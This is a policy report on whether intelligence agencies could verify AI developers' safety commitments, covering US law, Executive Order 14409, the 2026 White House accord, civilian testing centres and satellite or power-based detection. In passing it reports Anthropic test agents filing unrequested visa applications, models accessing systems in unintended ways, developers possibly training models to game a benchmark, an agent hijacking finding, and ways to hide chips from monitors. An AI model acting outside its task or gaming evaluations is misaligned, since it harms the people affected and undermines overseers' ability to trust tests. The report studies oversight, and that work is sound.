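# Intelligence agencies and the verification of AI developers' safety commitments

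## What would be checked, by which agencies and with what data

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable available, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Since September 2023, many of them have published safety commitments, which are statements about how they will test, secure, monitor, release or pause their models. Sixteen companies signed a shared set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, counted twelve companies that had published their own policies by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House, also voluntary, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

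Few of these promises are legally binding. One exception is in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Elsewhere, outsiders must rely mostly on the companies' own accounts of whether they keep their promises.

One proposal is to have intelligence agencies check whether AI developers keep their safety commitments. An intelligence agency is a state body that collects or analyses information by secret means. Such agencies have cleared staff, secure buildings and long experience in uncovering what people want to hide, but some also have a record of collecting more information than the law allowed. In August 2026, a top official said that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

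### What verification means

Verification means gathering and judging evidence, beyond the developer's own word, on whether the developer keeps a stated commitment, such as "we test every model for cyber misuse before release". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in nearly the same way, for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true.

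To verify that sentence, someone needs a list of the models the company released, the date of each release, and test records with earlier dates. A good part of the work is settling what the promise means before checking those records, such as whether "every model" includes a small update, and whether "release" includes giving the model to the company's own engineers or to a few favoured customers. The checker also needs to know whether the company tested the version it shipped or an earlier one, and whether the testers tried hard or just made some easy requests and recorded that the model failed.

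A capability evaluation, by contrast, tests what a model can do. An evaluator might have the model try to break into practice networks and record how often it succeeds. The result is useful, but it doesn't show whether the developer kept its promise. A developer that never tested its model broke its promise even if the model turns out to be useless at hacking. If a model turns out to be dangerous but its developer tested it thoroughly and then restricted it, the developer kept its promise. The classified cyber benchmark in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, is a capability evaluation.

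Auditing is broader than verification and usually includes it. In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They sort AI audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, but they concede that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For the cyber promise, the lowest level roughly amounts to reading the company's test report, while the highest would mean being sure that no untested model could have been released.

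Police investigate suspected crimes. Breaking a voluntary promise is generally not a crime, though a false public statement about testing might amount to fraud or deceptive trading. A verifier checks companies routinely, including those nobody suspects. Foreign intelligence collection covers the plans and capabilities of foreign powers, organisations and persons. It depends on the subject not knowing about it, and its results go to ministers and generals and seldom to the public. It can still produce evidence for verification, for example if an agency reads a foreign developer's email and learns that the developer skipped its cyber tests. Using the same method against a domestic developer runs into legal limits.

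Verification usually relies on several pieces of evidence. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that developers tell governments in advance how long a training run will take, how much computing power it will use, what data go into it and how capable they expect the model to be. These figures should be roughly in proportion to one another. If they are, each makes the others somewhat more credible, and any mismatch shows a government what to ask about next.

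### Six commitments and what a breach looks like

Six commitments matter most here, and they differ a good deal in how easily anyone could catch a developer breaking them.

The most drastic commitment is to pause training. Eight of the twelve policies in METR's December 2025 comparison set conditions for halting development, typically that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability before the safeguards for that level are ready. A developer breaches the commitment if it continues a training run after the condition is met. An outside observer might see that chips are still drawing power, but this proves little, because the developer could be serving customers or training another model. The developer also controls the trigger, since it does not have to stop if it never records the dangerous result.

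In the cyber example, the developer commits to testing a model before release. Nine of the twelve policies specify when or how often tests take place, but only seven commit developers to drawing out a model's full capability during testing. The second commitment matters because a developer could subtly breach its promise by running a weak test, which would technically count as testing but wouldn't show what the model can do.

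All twelve policies provide for restricting dangerous capabilities once a model is in use. Under OpenAI's policy, the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A breach might be a filter that someone switched off to please a large customer, or an account outside the approved group with full access to the model's hacking skills. An outsider can test the public product for missing filters, while evidence of unapproved access would be in the developer's access records.

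Securing weights appears in eleven of the twelve. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and whoever copies them can run it. A verifier looks for gaps between promised and actual protection, such as an engineer who can copy the weights alone when the policy requires two people. Theft is a poor test of compliance because a capable state can steal weights from a developer that kept all its security promises, while weights can sit on a badly guarded server for a year without anyone noticing. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, considers the leading American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party.

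Reporting incidents means telling a government body or the public when a model does harm or acts outside its developer's control. METR's list of nine common elements has no separate entry for it. A developer breaks this commitment by not reporting an incident, or by reporting it late and leaving out the worst part. Of the six commitments, this is the hardest to verify from the developer's documents, because a company that hides its incidents files the same empty report as one that had none. The verifier has to learn of the incident some other way. CSET expects companies to hesitate to report incidents because of the risk to their reputations.

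The plans to appoint auditors and board committees have dates, so anyone can tell if they are missed. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the accord's signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and would "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027. However, a company could meet both dates with an auditor who reads only what the company sends and may see nothing that matters.

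Many promises are worded in ways that make them hard to verify. The Seoul signatories committed to assessing risks before and during training "as appropriate", and it is hard to say what would breach that commitment. All twelve policies in METR's comparison also allow for revisions, so a verifier has to establish which version was in force at the relevant time.

### What the agencies do

Foreign intelligence agencies collect information about other countries. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) relies mainly on human sources, people who pass on secrets. The NSA collects signals intelligence by intercepting communications and other electronic signals, and its director manages this work for the whole US intelligence community. GCHQ is Britain's counterpart to the NSA.

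Domestic security agencies counter spies, terrorists and saboteurs within their own countries. In Britain this is the job of MI5, whose officers cannot make arrests and leave them to the police. In the United States it is the job of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which is also a police force. *Executive Order 12333* (1981, Department of Defense copy), which governs American intelligence work, assigns the FBI to coordinate counterintelligence and the secret collection of intelligence from human sources inside the country, and the CIA to do the same outside it.

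Cyber defence does not fit this division neatly. The NSA listens to foreign networks and also helps to protect military and other national-security networks. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British companies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, is part of the Department of Homeland Security and is not an intelligence agency.

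Each agency could help check the cyber promise. NSA or GCHQ specialists could judge whether a developer's hacking test was serious. The FBI or MI5 might discover that a foreign service had recruited someone with access to the weights. The CIA might learn what a developer abroad was doing. But none of these agencies regularly judges whether a company has been honest with the public. The promise to secure weights comes closest to fitting their usual work, because they also want to stop foreign spies.

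CSET's proposals take the same approach. It wants the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to explore how companies could reach the highest levels of security. For whistleblowers who report that a company's actions do not match its commitments, it suggests a secure line to a civilian office, either the testing centre or Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. The testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), may not be fully independent of politics. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

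### Legal limits on intelligence work inside the United States

Congress created the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947 and kept it out of domestic policing. Under the current text, reproduced by Justia, the agency's director has "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". The CIA therefore cannot order a company in San Francisco to produce its test logs. The Rockefeller Commission's *Legal Analysis*, part of a 1975 inquiry into the CIA's domestic activities, added that everything the agency does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence. Checking whether an American company is honest with its own customers hardly meets that requirement. The statutory bar applies only to the CIA, and other rules govern the NSA and the FBI.

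The most important of these is Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President Bush amended in 2008. It protects "United States persons", a term that includes most companies incorporated in the country, so an American frontier developer is itself a protected person, separately from its staff. The CIA's *Executive Order 12333 United States Intelligence Activities* (2023) reproduces the opening of section 2.3, under which agencies may collect, keep or share information about such persons only under procedures approved by the Attorney General. The same section forbids agencies other than the FBI to collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. This comes close to directly prohibiting the NSA from secretly monitoring an American developer.

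The order also restricts methods. Agencies need high-level approval, including the Attorney General's, for electronic surveillance, monitoring devices and "unconsented physical searches", as The Daily Signal's *What Guides the US Intelligence Community* (2016) explains, and they must use the least intrusive technique feasible. They also cannot freely place undercover officers in companies. The *CLPO Information Paper on 2008 Revision to EO 12333*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, confirms that the 2008 revision kept the limits on undisclosed participation in American organisations. Oversight of the order is internal to the executive branch, as PolicyRisk's *Executive Order 12333* (2026) points out, so the order provides for no review by a judge, and a president can amend it with a signature.

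Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, the government must ordinarily persuade a special court before it can wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. It has to show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and a developer does not become either merely by exaggerating its testing. Section 702 of the act, added later, covers foreigners outside the country and forbids the government to target Americans. An agency might collect an American developer's messages because a foreign target wrote to it, but the agency may not target the foreigner as a pretext for reading them.

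All of this concerns secret collection. If an official openly asks to inspect a developer's server room, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution applies. It forbids unreasonable searches and protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho refused to let a workplace-safety inspector into its working areas, and the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant. The Court also made such warrants fairly easy to get, because the government does not have to suspect a violation and can show that it chose the firm under a neutral inspection plan.

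The warrant requirement has an exception for closely regulated trades. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court allowed police to inspect a junkyard without a warrant because the state regulated junkyards closely and its statute limited inspections in time, place and scope. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it refused to extend the exception to hotels and said it had recognized only four such trades: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. AI development seems unlikely to qualify, because the federal arrangements for frontier models are voluntary and Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. An inspector who came to a developer's office uninvited would need a warrant and a statute under which to request it.

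### What consent changes

Most of these obstacles no longer apply if the developer agrees. A search with valid consent needs no warrant. The restriction in Executive Order 12333 applies only to searches without consent, and the order separately permits agencies to collect information with the consent of the person concerned. The law therefore treats an NSA analyst who examines test logs at a developer's invitation, under a written agreement, quite differently from one who hacks in to read them.

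A developer's consent covers only what it agreed to, so permission to run a model does not extend to reading staff email. Consent must also be voluntary, and a company could argue that it signed only because officials hinted that it would otherwise lose contracts. Consent cannot give an agency a function that Congress withheld, so the CIA would still have no internal-security functions even if every developer agreed. A company also cannot waive other people's rights. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what a provider may disclose to the government from its customers' messages, though how far the law covers conversations with an AI model is debatable.

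Under Executive Order 14409, the government's checks depend only partly on developers' consent. Developers choose whether to give the government early access, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment of whether their model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the agency decides this with a classified benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest.

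The larger problem with consent is practical, because a developer can refuse or withdraw it, and one with something to hide has the most reason to do so. Consent makes verification lawful but leaves it optional, unless a statute or contract imposes consequences for refusal.

### What data a verifier might collect

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of how a company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff interviews, with more access when they seek greater assurance. An intelligence agency doing this work might ask for similar access, as well as users' conversations with the model. The table lists misuse, where the agency uses the data for another purpose, separately from leaks, where someone else obtains the data. A purpose-limitation rule would forbid such misuse.

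| Data | What it could help to verify | Who is harmed if the agency misuses it | Who is harmed if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whether the released model is the one the developer tested | The developer, whose product the agency could run without paying; people the agency targets with it | The developer, which loses its main asset; the public, if criminals or hostile states run the model without safeguards |
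| Code and training methods | Whether training stopped; whether the model changed after testing | The developer, if its methods reach a rival or a state project | The developer and its investors, as competitors catch up cheaply |
| Dangerous-capability results | Whether tests took place and what they found | Owners of vulnerable software, if the agency keeps the flaws for its own hacking | Anyone whom an attacker could harm with a guide to what the model does best |
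| Security designs | Whether protection of the weights matches the promise | The developer, if the agency later uses the plans to get in unasked | The developer, and then the public, since thieves have a map to the weights |
| User conversations | Whether restrictions work in practice; whether incidents went unreported | Users, above all journalists, lawyers, patients and political opponents | Users, through exposure or blackmail |
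| Staff records | Whether the developer vets people with access to weights | Employees, especially whistleblowers and those with family abroad | Employees whom a foreign service could bribe or threaten |

The developer can at least partly weigh the risks in the first four rows when it decides whether to cooperate. Users and employees are in a worse position because they bear the harm from an agreement the company makes.

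How much of this a verifier needs depends on the promise. For the cyber-testing example, dated test records, some way of matching the tested model to the released one and a few interviews would provide most of the evidence, and nobody would have to read users' conversations. Checking incident reporting requires more user data, because the evidence of a hidden incident may exist only there. Security promises often need less detail than one might expect, at least in public. Belfield suggests that a company state openly whether its security meets its commitments, and tell only trusted bodies, such as its home government, which of the five RAND security levels it has reached and by what measures.

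## The roles agencies hold under orders and agreements in 2026

In 2026 the US government gave its intelligence officials several new roles dealing with frontier developers. The director of the NSA decides which models have dangerous cyber capabilities, and the NSA is supposed to help companies protect their data centres. The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, chairs a White House task force on AI. None of these roles clearly includes verifying that developers keep their safety commitments, although the task force comes close.

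### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic's new model Mythos, which the company called "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity, alarmed governments, banks and utilities. Mythos also helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review of new models, according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

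Section 3 of the White House order covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA's director) 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models, measures advanced cyber capabilities. The departments must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no figure or sample tasks. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the order itself therefore did not define the term.

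The NSA's director makes the "determination", though the drafting leaves it slightly unclear whether this means the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. The director must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official who coordinates cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War, but does not need their agreement. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs the civilian testing centre, has a say in the design of the process but is not among those the director must consult on the determination. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compared the signed order with a draft from May and found that Commerce joined the consultation chain only after that draft.

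Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model under development would qualify as covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days thus come before a limited release to selected organisations, which may come well before a public release. They do not come before the developer's own use of the model, so its engineers could work with a new model for months before the government's period began. This matters if the company has also promised to test models before internal use.

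The May draft would have allowed 90 days, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also reported, while some in the industry had pushed for 14. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks, that major developers may decline to take part, and that the criteria for covered models may be too narrow.

Access must come with "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (theft or leaks by people with legitimate access), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on use could matter as much to a developer as the one on secrecy, because it could stop an agency that received a model for testing from running it in its own operations. The order only lists these protections and leaves their content to the framework. It also creates no rights enforceable in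 court against the government, so a developer that believed the NSA had misused its model would have to sue under a contract or some other law.

The Congressional Research Service notes that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

The bar on mandatory licensing also covers preclearance and permits, so the order gives nobody the power to stop the release of a model that the NSA's director designates as covered. But the government has other means. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

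These assessments measure capability, not compliance, but the results could still be useful to a verifier. If a developer published a low hacking score for a model and the NSA got a much higher one from the same version, that would suggest the developer's testers did not try very hard. But the order provides only for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and it does not require anyone to compare them with the developer's public statements.

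### The unpublished framework and access to "all" models

The 60 days ended on 1 August. The administration finalised the framework that month but did not publish it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the process remained confidential.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), the White House told leading developers in August that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. This exclusion is strange if the aim is to catch dangerous capabilities early. Testing before release arguably matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

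In August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted access to "all" models. He said it was discussing the White House's testing directive with several companies but, as DiMolfetta noted, he did not name the companies taking part. He also did not confirm that any of them had given the agency an unreleased model, or that the pre-release arrangement was fully running.

ExecutiveGov's account suggests that much of the NSA's interest is in using the models, since rapid progress is pushing the agency to buy and field AI faster. Kosiba's remark was not a demand to inspect every developer. Access could mean using a service that the company hosts, running a model inside a government-controlled environment, or using one to test the security of classified networks. A company that hosts the model can usually see roughly how much the agency uses it and can cut off access, but it may not be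 able to see how a copy on government servers is used at all.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, also from June, partly explains this interest. It is meant to give the most advanced AI to "warfighters and intelligence professionals", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The memorandum also directs the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA's AI Security Center and the departments of Defense and Energy to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this help could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support.

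The NSA may therefore judge a developer's model, buy it and advise on how to protect it. The technical work in one role helps with the others, because people who have defended a data centre know where to look for weak points. The roles also create conflicts of interest. An agency that relies on a model for its own work has a reason not to anger the company that supplies it, and an adviser who approved a security plan may be slow to report that the plan failed. Neither the order nor the fact sheet on the memorandum describes an independent body to manage such conflicts.

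The order also gives the NSA a role in a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which is meant to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. The Treasury runs the clearinghouse with industry and consults the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. This work helps defenders, but the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, and unpatched flaws are valuable for doing that.

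### The dispute over the classified benchmark

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, has criticised the order for its secrecy. Christopher Koopman objected that developers cannot contest a test they cannot see, whereas Hickok's group campaigns for public accountability in AI policy. The public knows even less than the developers do, as it cannot see the tasks, the threshold, the results or the framework that governs access.

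The order does not explain why the benchmark must be classified, but some reasons are fairly obvious. Realistic hacking tests may contain software flaws that the NSA knows about and foreign governments do not. The threshold could reveal which attacks the agency considers hard to stop. Developers who knew the tasks could also train a model to do badly on them, or to do well only on them, and either would make the results unreliable.

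These reasons justify hiding the test items, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding how many models the NSA has assessed, how a developer can challenge a designation, or what the agency may do with a model after the 30 days. The government could publish all of that without helping an attacker. Developers have said little against the secrecy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026), although OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions with broad input, "to promote accountability and public trust". The current framework fits that description poorly because it is unpublished and built around a classified test.

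The secrecy also makes verification harder. If an official says that a developer "passed", outsiders cannot tell whether the model was weak, its safeguards were strong, or the test was easy. A proposal to bring outside assessors into the process would partly address this.

### The civilian testing centre

The United States already had a civilian body for testing frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and later became CAISSI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards.

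CAISI works through agreements with developers. The first, signed by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, gave the centre access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that testers can measure what the underlying model can do. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

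The centre also leads the interagency Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, set up in November 2024. Its founding members included the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and the NSA took part through the Department of Defense. The taskforce let a civilian office lead the testing and draw on specialists from the security agencies as needed. Executive Order 14409 partly reverses this arrangement for cyber capabilities, because the NSA's director makes the determination and Commerce only contributes to the process.

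The centre's main weakness is probably its lack of resources. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Gold that the centre had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the large technology companies whose models it tests. The original agreements also did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Like the NSA, CAISI mostly measures capability. Its work comes closer to verification when it tests safeguards, because many developers promise to restrict what users can do with a model. In 2025, the centre found ways for an attacker to hijack OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users, and OpenAI fixed them. Such tests show whether a restriction works at the time of testing, but they do not give the centre access to the company's records of incidents or of who can copy its weights.

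### The White House accord and its deadlines

The accord of 29 September 2026 does concern developers' conduct. It is a one-page document that President Trump signed with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it describes four layers of controls and audits. As The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* sets out, each company would:

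- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack or otherwise access systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee repairs.

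Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it imposes no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and set dates for these goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carried a report that still called the accord "nonbinding". The table's dates come from CNA's report of the White House statement, and its last column follows from the accord's four layers.

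| Date | What the companies agreed | Who judges whether they did it properly |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The company, which chooses both |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including monitoring for models that access systems in unexpected ways | The public can see the announcement; the internal team and the auditor assess the controls |
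| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | The internal team and the auditor |
| 31 January 2027, as an aim | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | The committee, which belongs to the company |

The companies therefore check themselves, with help from auditors they hire. These checks could still be valuable if the auditors are competent and have wide access, since financial auditors also work for the companies they audit. But financial auditors follow published standards and risk losing their licences, while AI auditors have no common standards or licences. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that having no government licensing is an advantage because it keeps the system flexible. Without licensing, though, a developer can also look for an auditor who asks easy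 questions.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, could punish companies for breaking public commitments. This is the most plausible route to federal enforcement of the accord. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, which neither CAISI nor the NSA can do under its current arrangements. But the FTC would have to show that a company misled people, and a promise of "robust" controls is so vague that it would be hard to break. In California, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does not follow its published safety framework.

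### The task force under the Director of National Intelligence

On 4 October, five days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (the administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" in official documents). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Its tasks include reviewing how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and recommending how the government should respond, including under its existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

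El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* observed on 5 October that nothing released so far gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. This changed somewhat within two weeks. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord, and Michael took responsibility for designing a system for companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

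Clayton then described the work in stronger terms, telling CNBC that the group had set out a "protocol and path" for making sure companies implement the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). On 17 October he said in a television interview, "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat." MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) also reported that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting.

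The task force can call meetings, ask for information and criticise a company in public, but it has not published any power to enter a developer's premises or demand its records. The comparison with a police officer therefore overstates its known powers, since an officer can stop a suspect and a court can punish the offender. Clayton's position does not give the task force these powers either. His office coordinates the intelligence agencies, which are still bound by the limits on collecting information about American companies when he leads the task force.

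The task force has spoken as if some duties were compulsory. After Anthropic disclosed that its test agents had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the task force said that notifying the government and repairing the damage were "not optional". Its statement did not specify a penalty, according to *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24. The White House said the first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, described the approach as using current law to get companies to behave responsibly.

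Under current law, Ferguson may matter more than Clayton, because the FTC has an established power to investigate whether companies deceived their customers and the intelligence director does not. Clayton is the most prominent intelligence official in American AI oversight, but Trump may have chosen him partly for his experience as a financial regulator. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he has cited financial regulators' joint work with banks on risk models as an example. His title is therefore not evidence that intelligence agencies are now checking the companies.

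At the meeting of 3 December, officials and companies agreed on dates, and the task force's leaders can ask in January whether the companies met them. If the 120 days run from the adoption of the charter, they end in mid-February 2027, so the recommendations could reflect the answers.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain separates model testing from intelligence more clearly than the United States does. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, and tries to defeat their safeguards. It publishes many of its findings, sometimes jointly with the American centre. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre keeps to security advice, such as the guidelines on building AI systems securely that it published with CISA in 2023.

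The two British bodies cooperate. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that grew into the institute, and the government said in 2025 that the institute would draw on the cyber centre's expertise. A civilian institute can therefore get help from intelligence specialists without letting them decide what it publishes. British arrangements are more open than the NSA's but no more compulsory, since the institute needs developers' consent to access unreleased models and has no legal power to check whether they have kept their commitments.

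The European Union has gone furthest in giving a civilian body formal powers. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. It also requires those whose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

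This comes much closer to verification than anything in Executive Order 14409. Many developers have signed a code of practice under the act that commits them to write and follow a safety and security framework, and the AI Office can monitor whether they do. Intelligence agencies have no formal role in this, and the act leaves national security to the member states. The AI Office could therefore demand evidence of a developer's security measures but might lack secret information about who was trying to defeat them. Its enforcement powers are also new, so there is little record yet of how well it can detect deliberate deception by a company.

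In China, the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and controls online content, has the main documented role. Under rules in force since August 2023, public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Providers must cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms when regulators ask. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and has domestic intelligence functions, was one of the bodies that issued the rules. These powers are compulsory, but the state uses much of its checking to look for politically forbidden content, so a verifier would learn little from it about cyber testing or the protection of weights.

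China's intelligence services also have broad legal powers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so a Chinese developer would find it hard to refuse an agency that wanted its weights or records. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance, but there is no public evidence that the intelligence services check whether the companies keep them. Any such checks are secret, so a foreign government could not rely on the results.

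## Analytical studies of what intelligence methods could detect

No government has published a test of how well its intelligence agencies can catch AI developers breaking safety commitments. The closest evidence comes from researchers who study how countries could verify international agreements on AI. They focus mostly on governments that hide chips or secretly train powerful models, so they write more about finding data centres than about detecting whether a company skipped a safety test.

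*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early catalogue of ten methods, based on a review of the literature on AI and arms control and informal conversations with experts. It describes a way to evade each method and a precedent from another field. A country can use five of the methods on its own: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Another three are inspections, which need the inspected country's permission, and the last two depend on special features in AI chips. Wasil and colleagues concede that the catalogue isn't systematic, and they don't estimate how often each method would work. They also leave to future research how to check that a developer carried out required safety tests.

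### Satellite images and electricity use

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that is hard to hide from above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites stop being useful for detecting data centres below about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre of that size fits in a fairly small building but needs an array of cooling towers, which would stand out because only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have even one. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a facility with 100 chips fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

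The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single open-source program for spotting data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies have better images and may well do better. However, the estimate does not account for attempts to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined country might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a country could put the chips underground or pump their heat into a large body of water.

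The locations of frontier developers' largest data centres are generally public knowledge. Most safety commitments are hard to verify because a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model, running safety tests or answering customers' questions.

Electricity use reveals a little more. An analyst who knows how much power a data centre draws can make a rough estimate of how much computing it does. The power figures might come from grid meters or, abroad, from spying on the utility. A steady 10-megawatt load does not prove that a site does AI work, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads.

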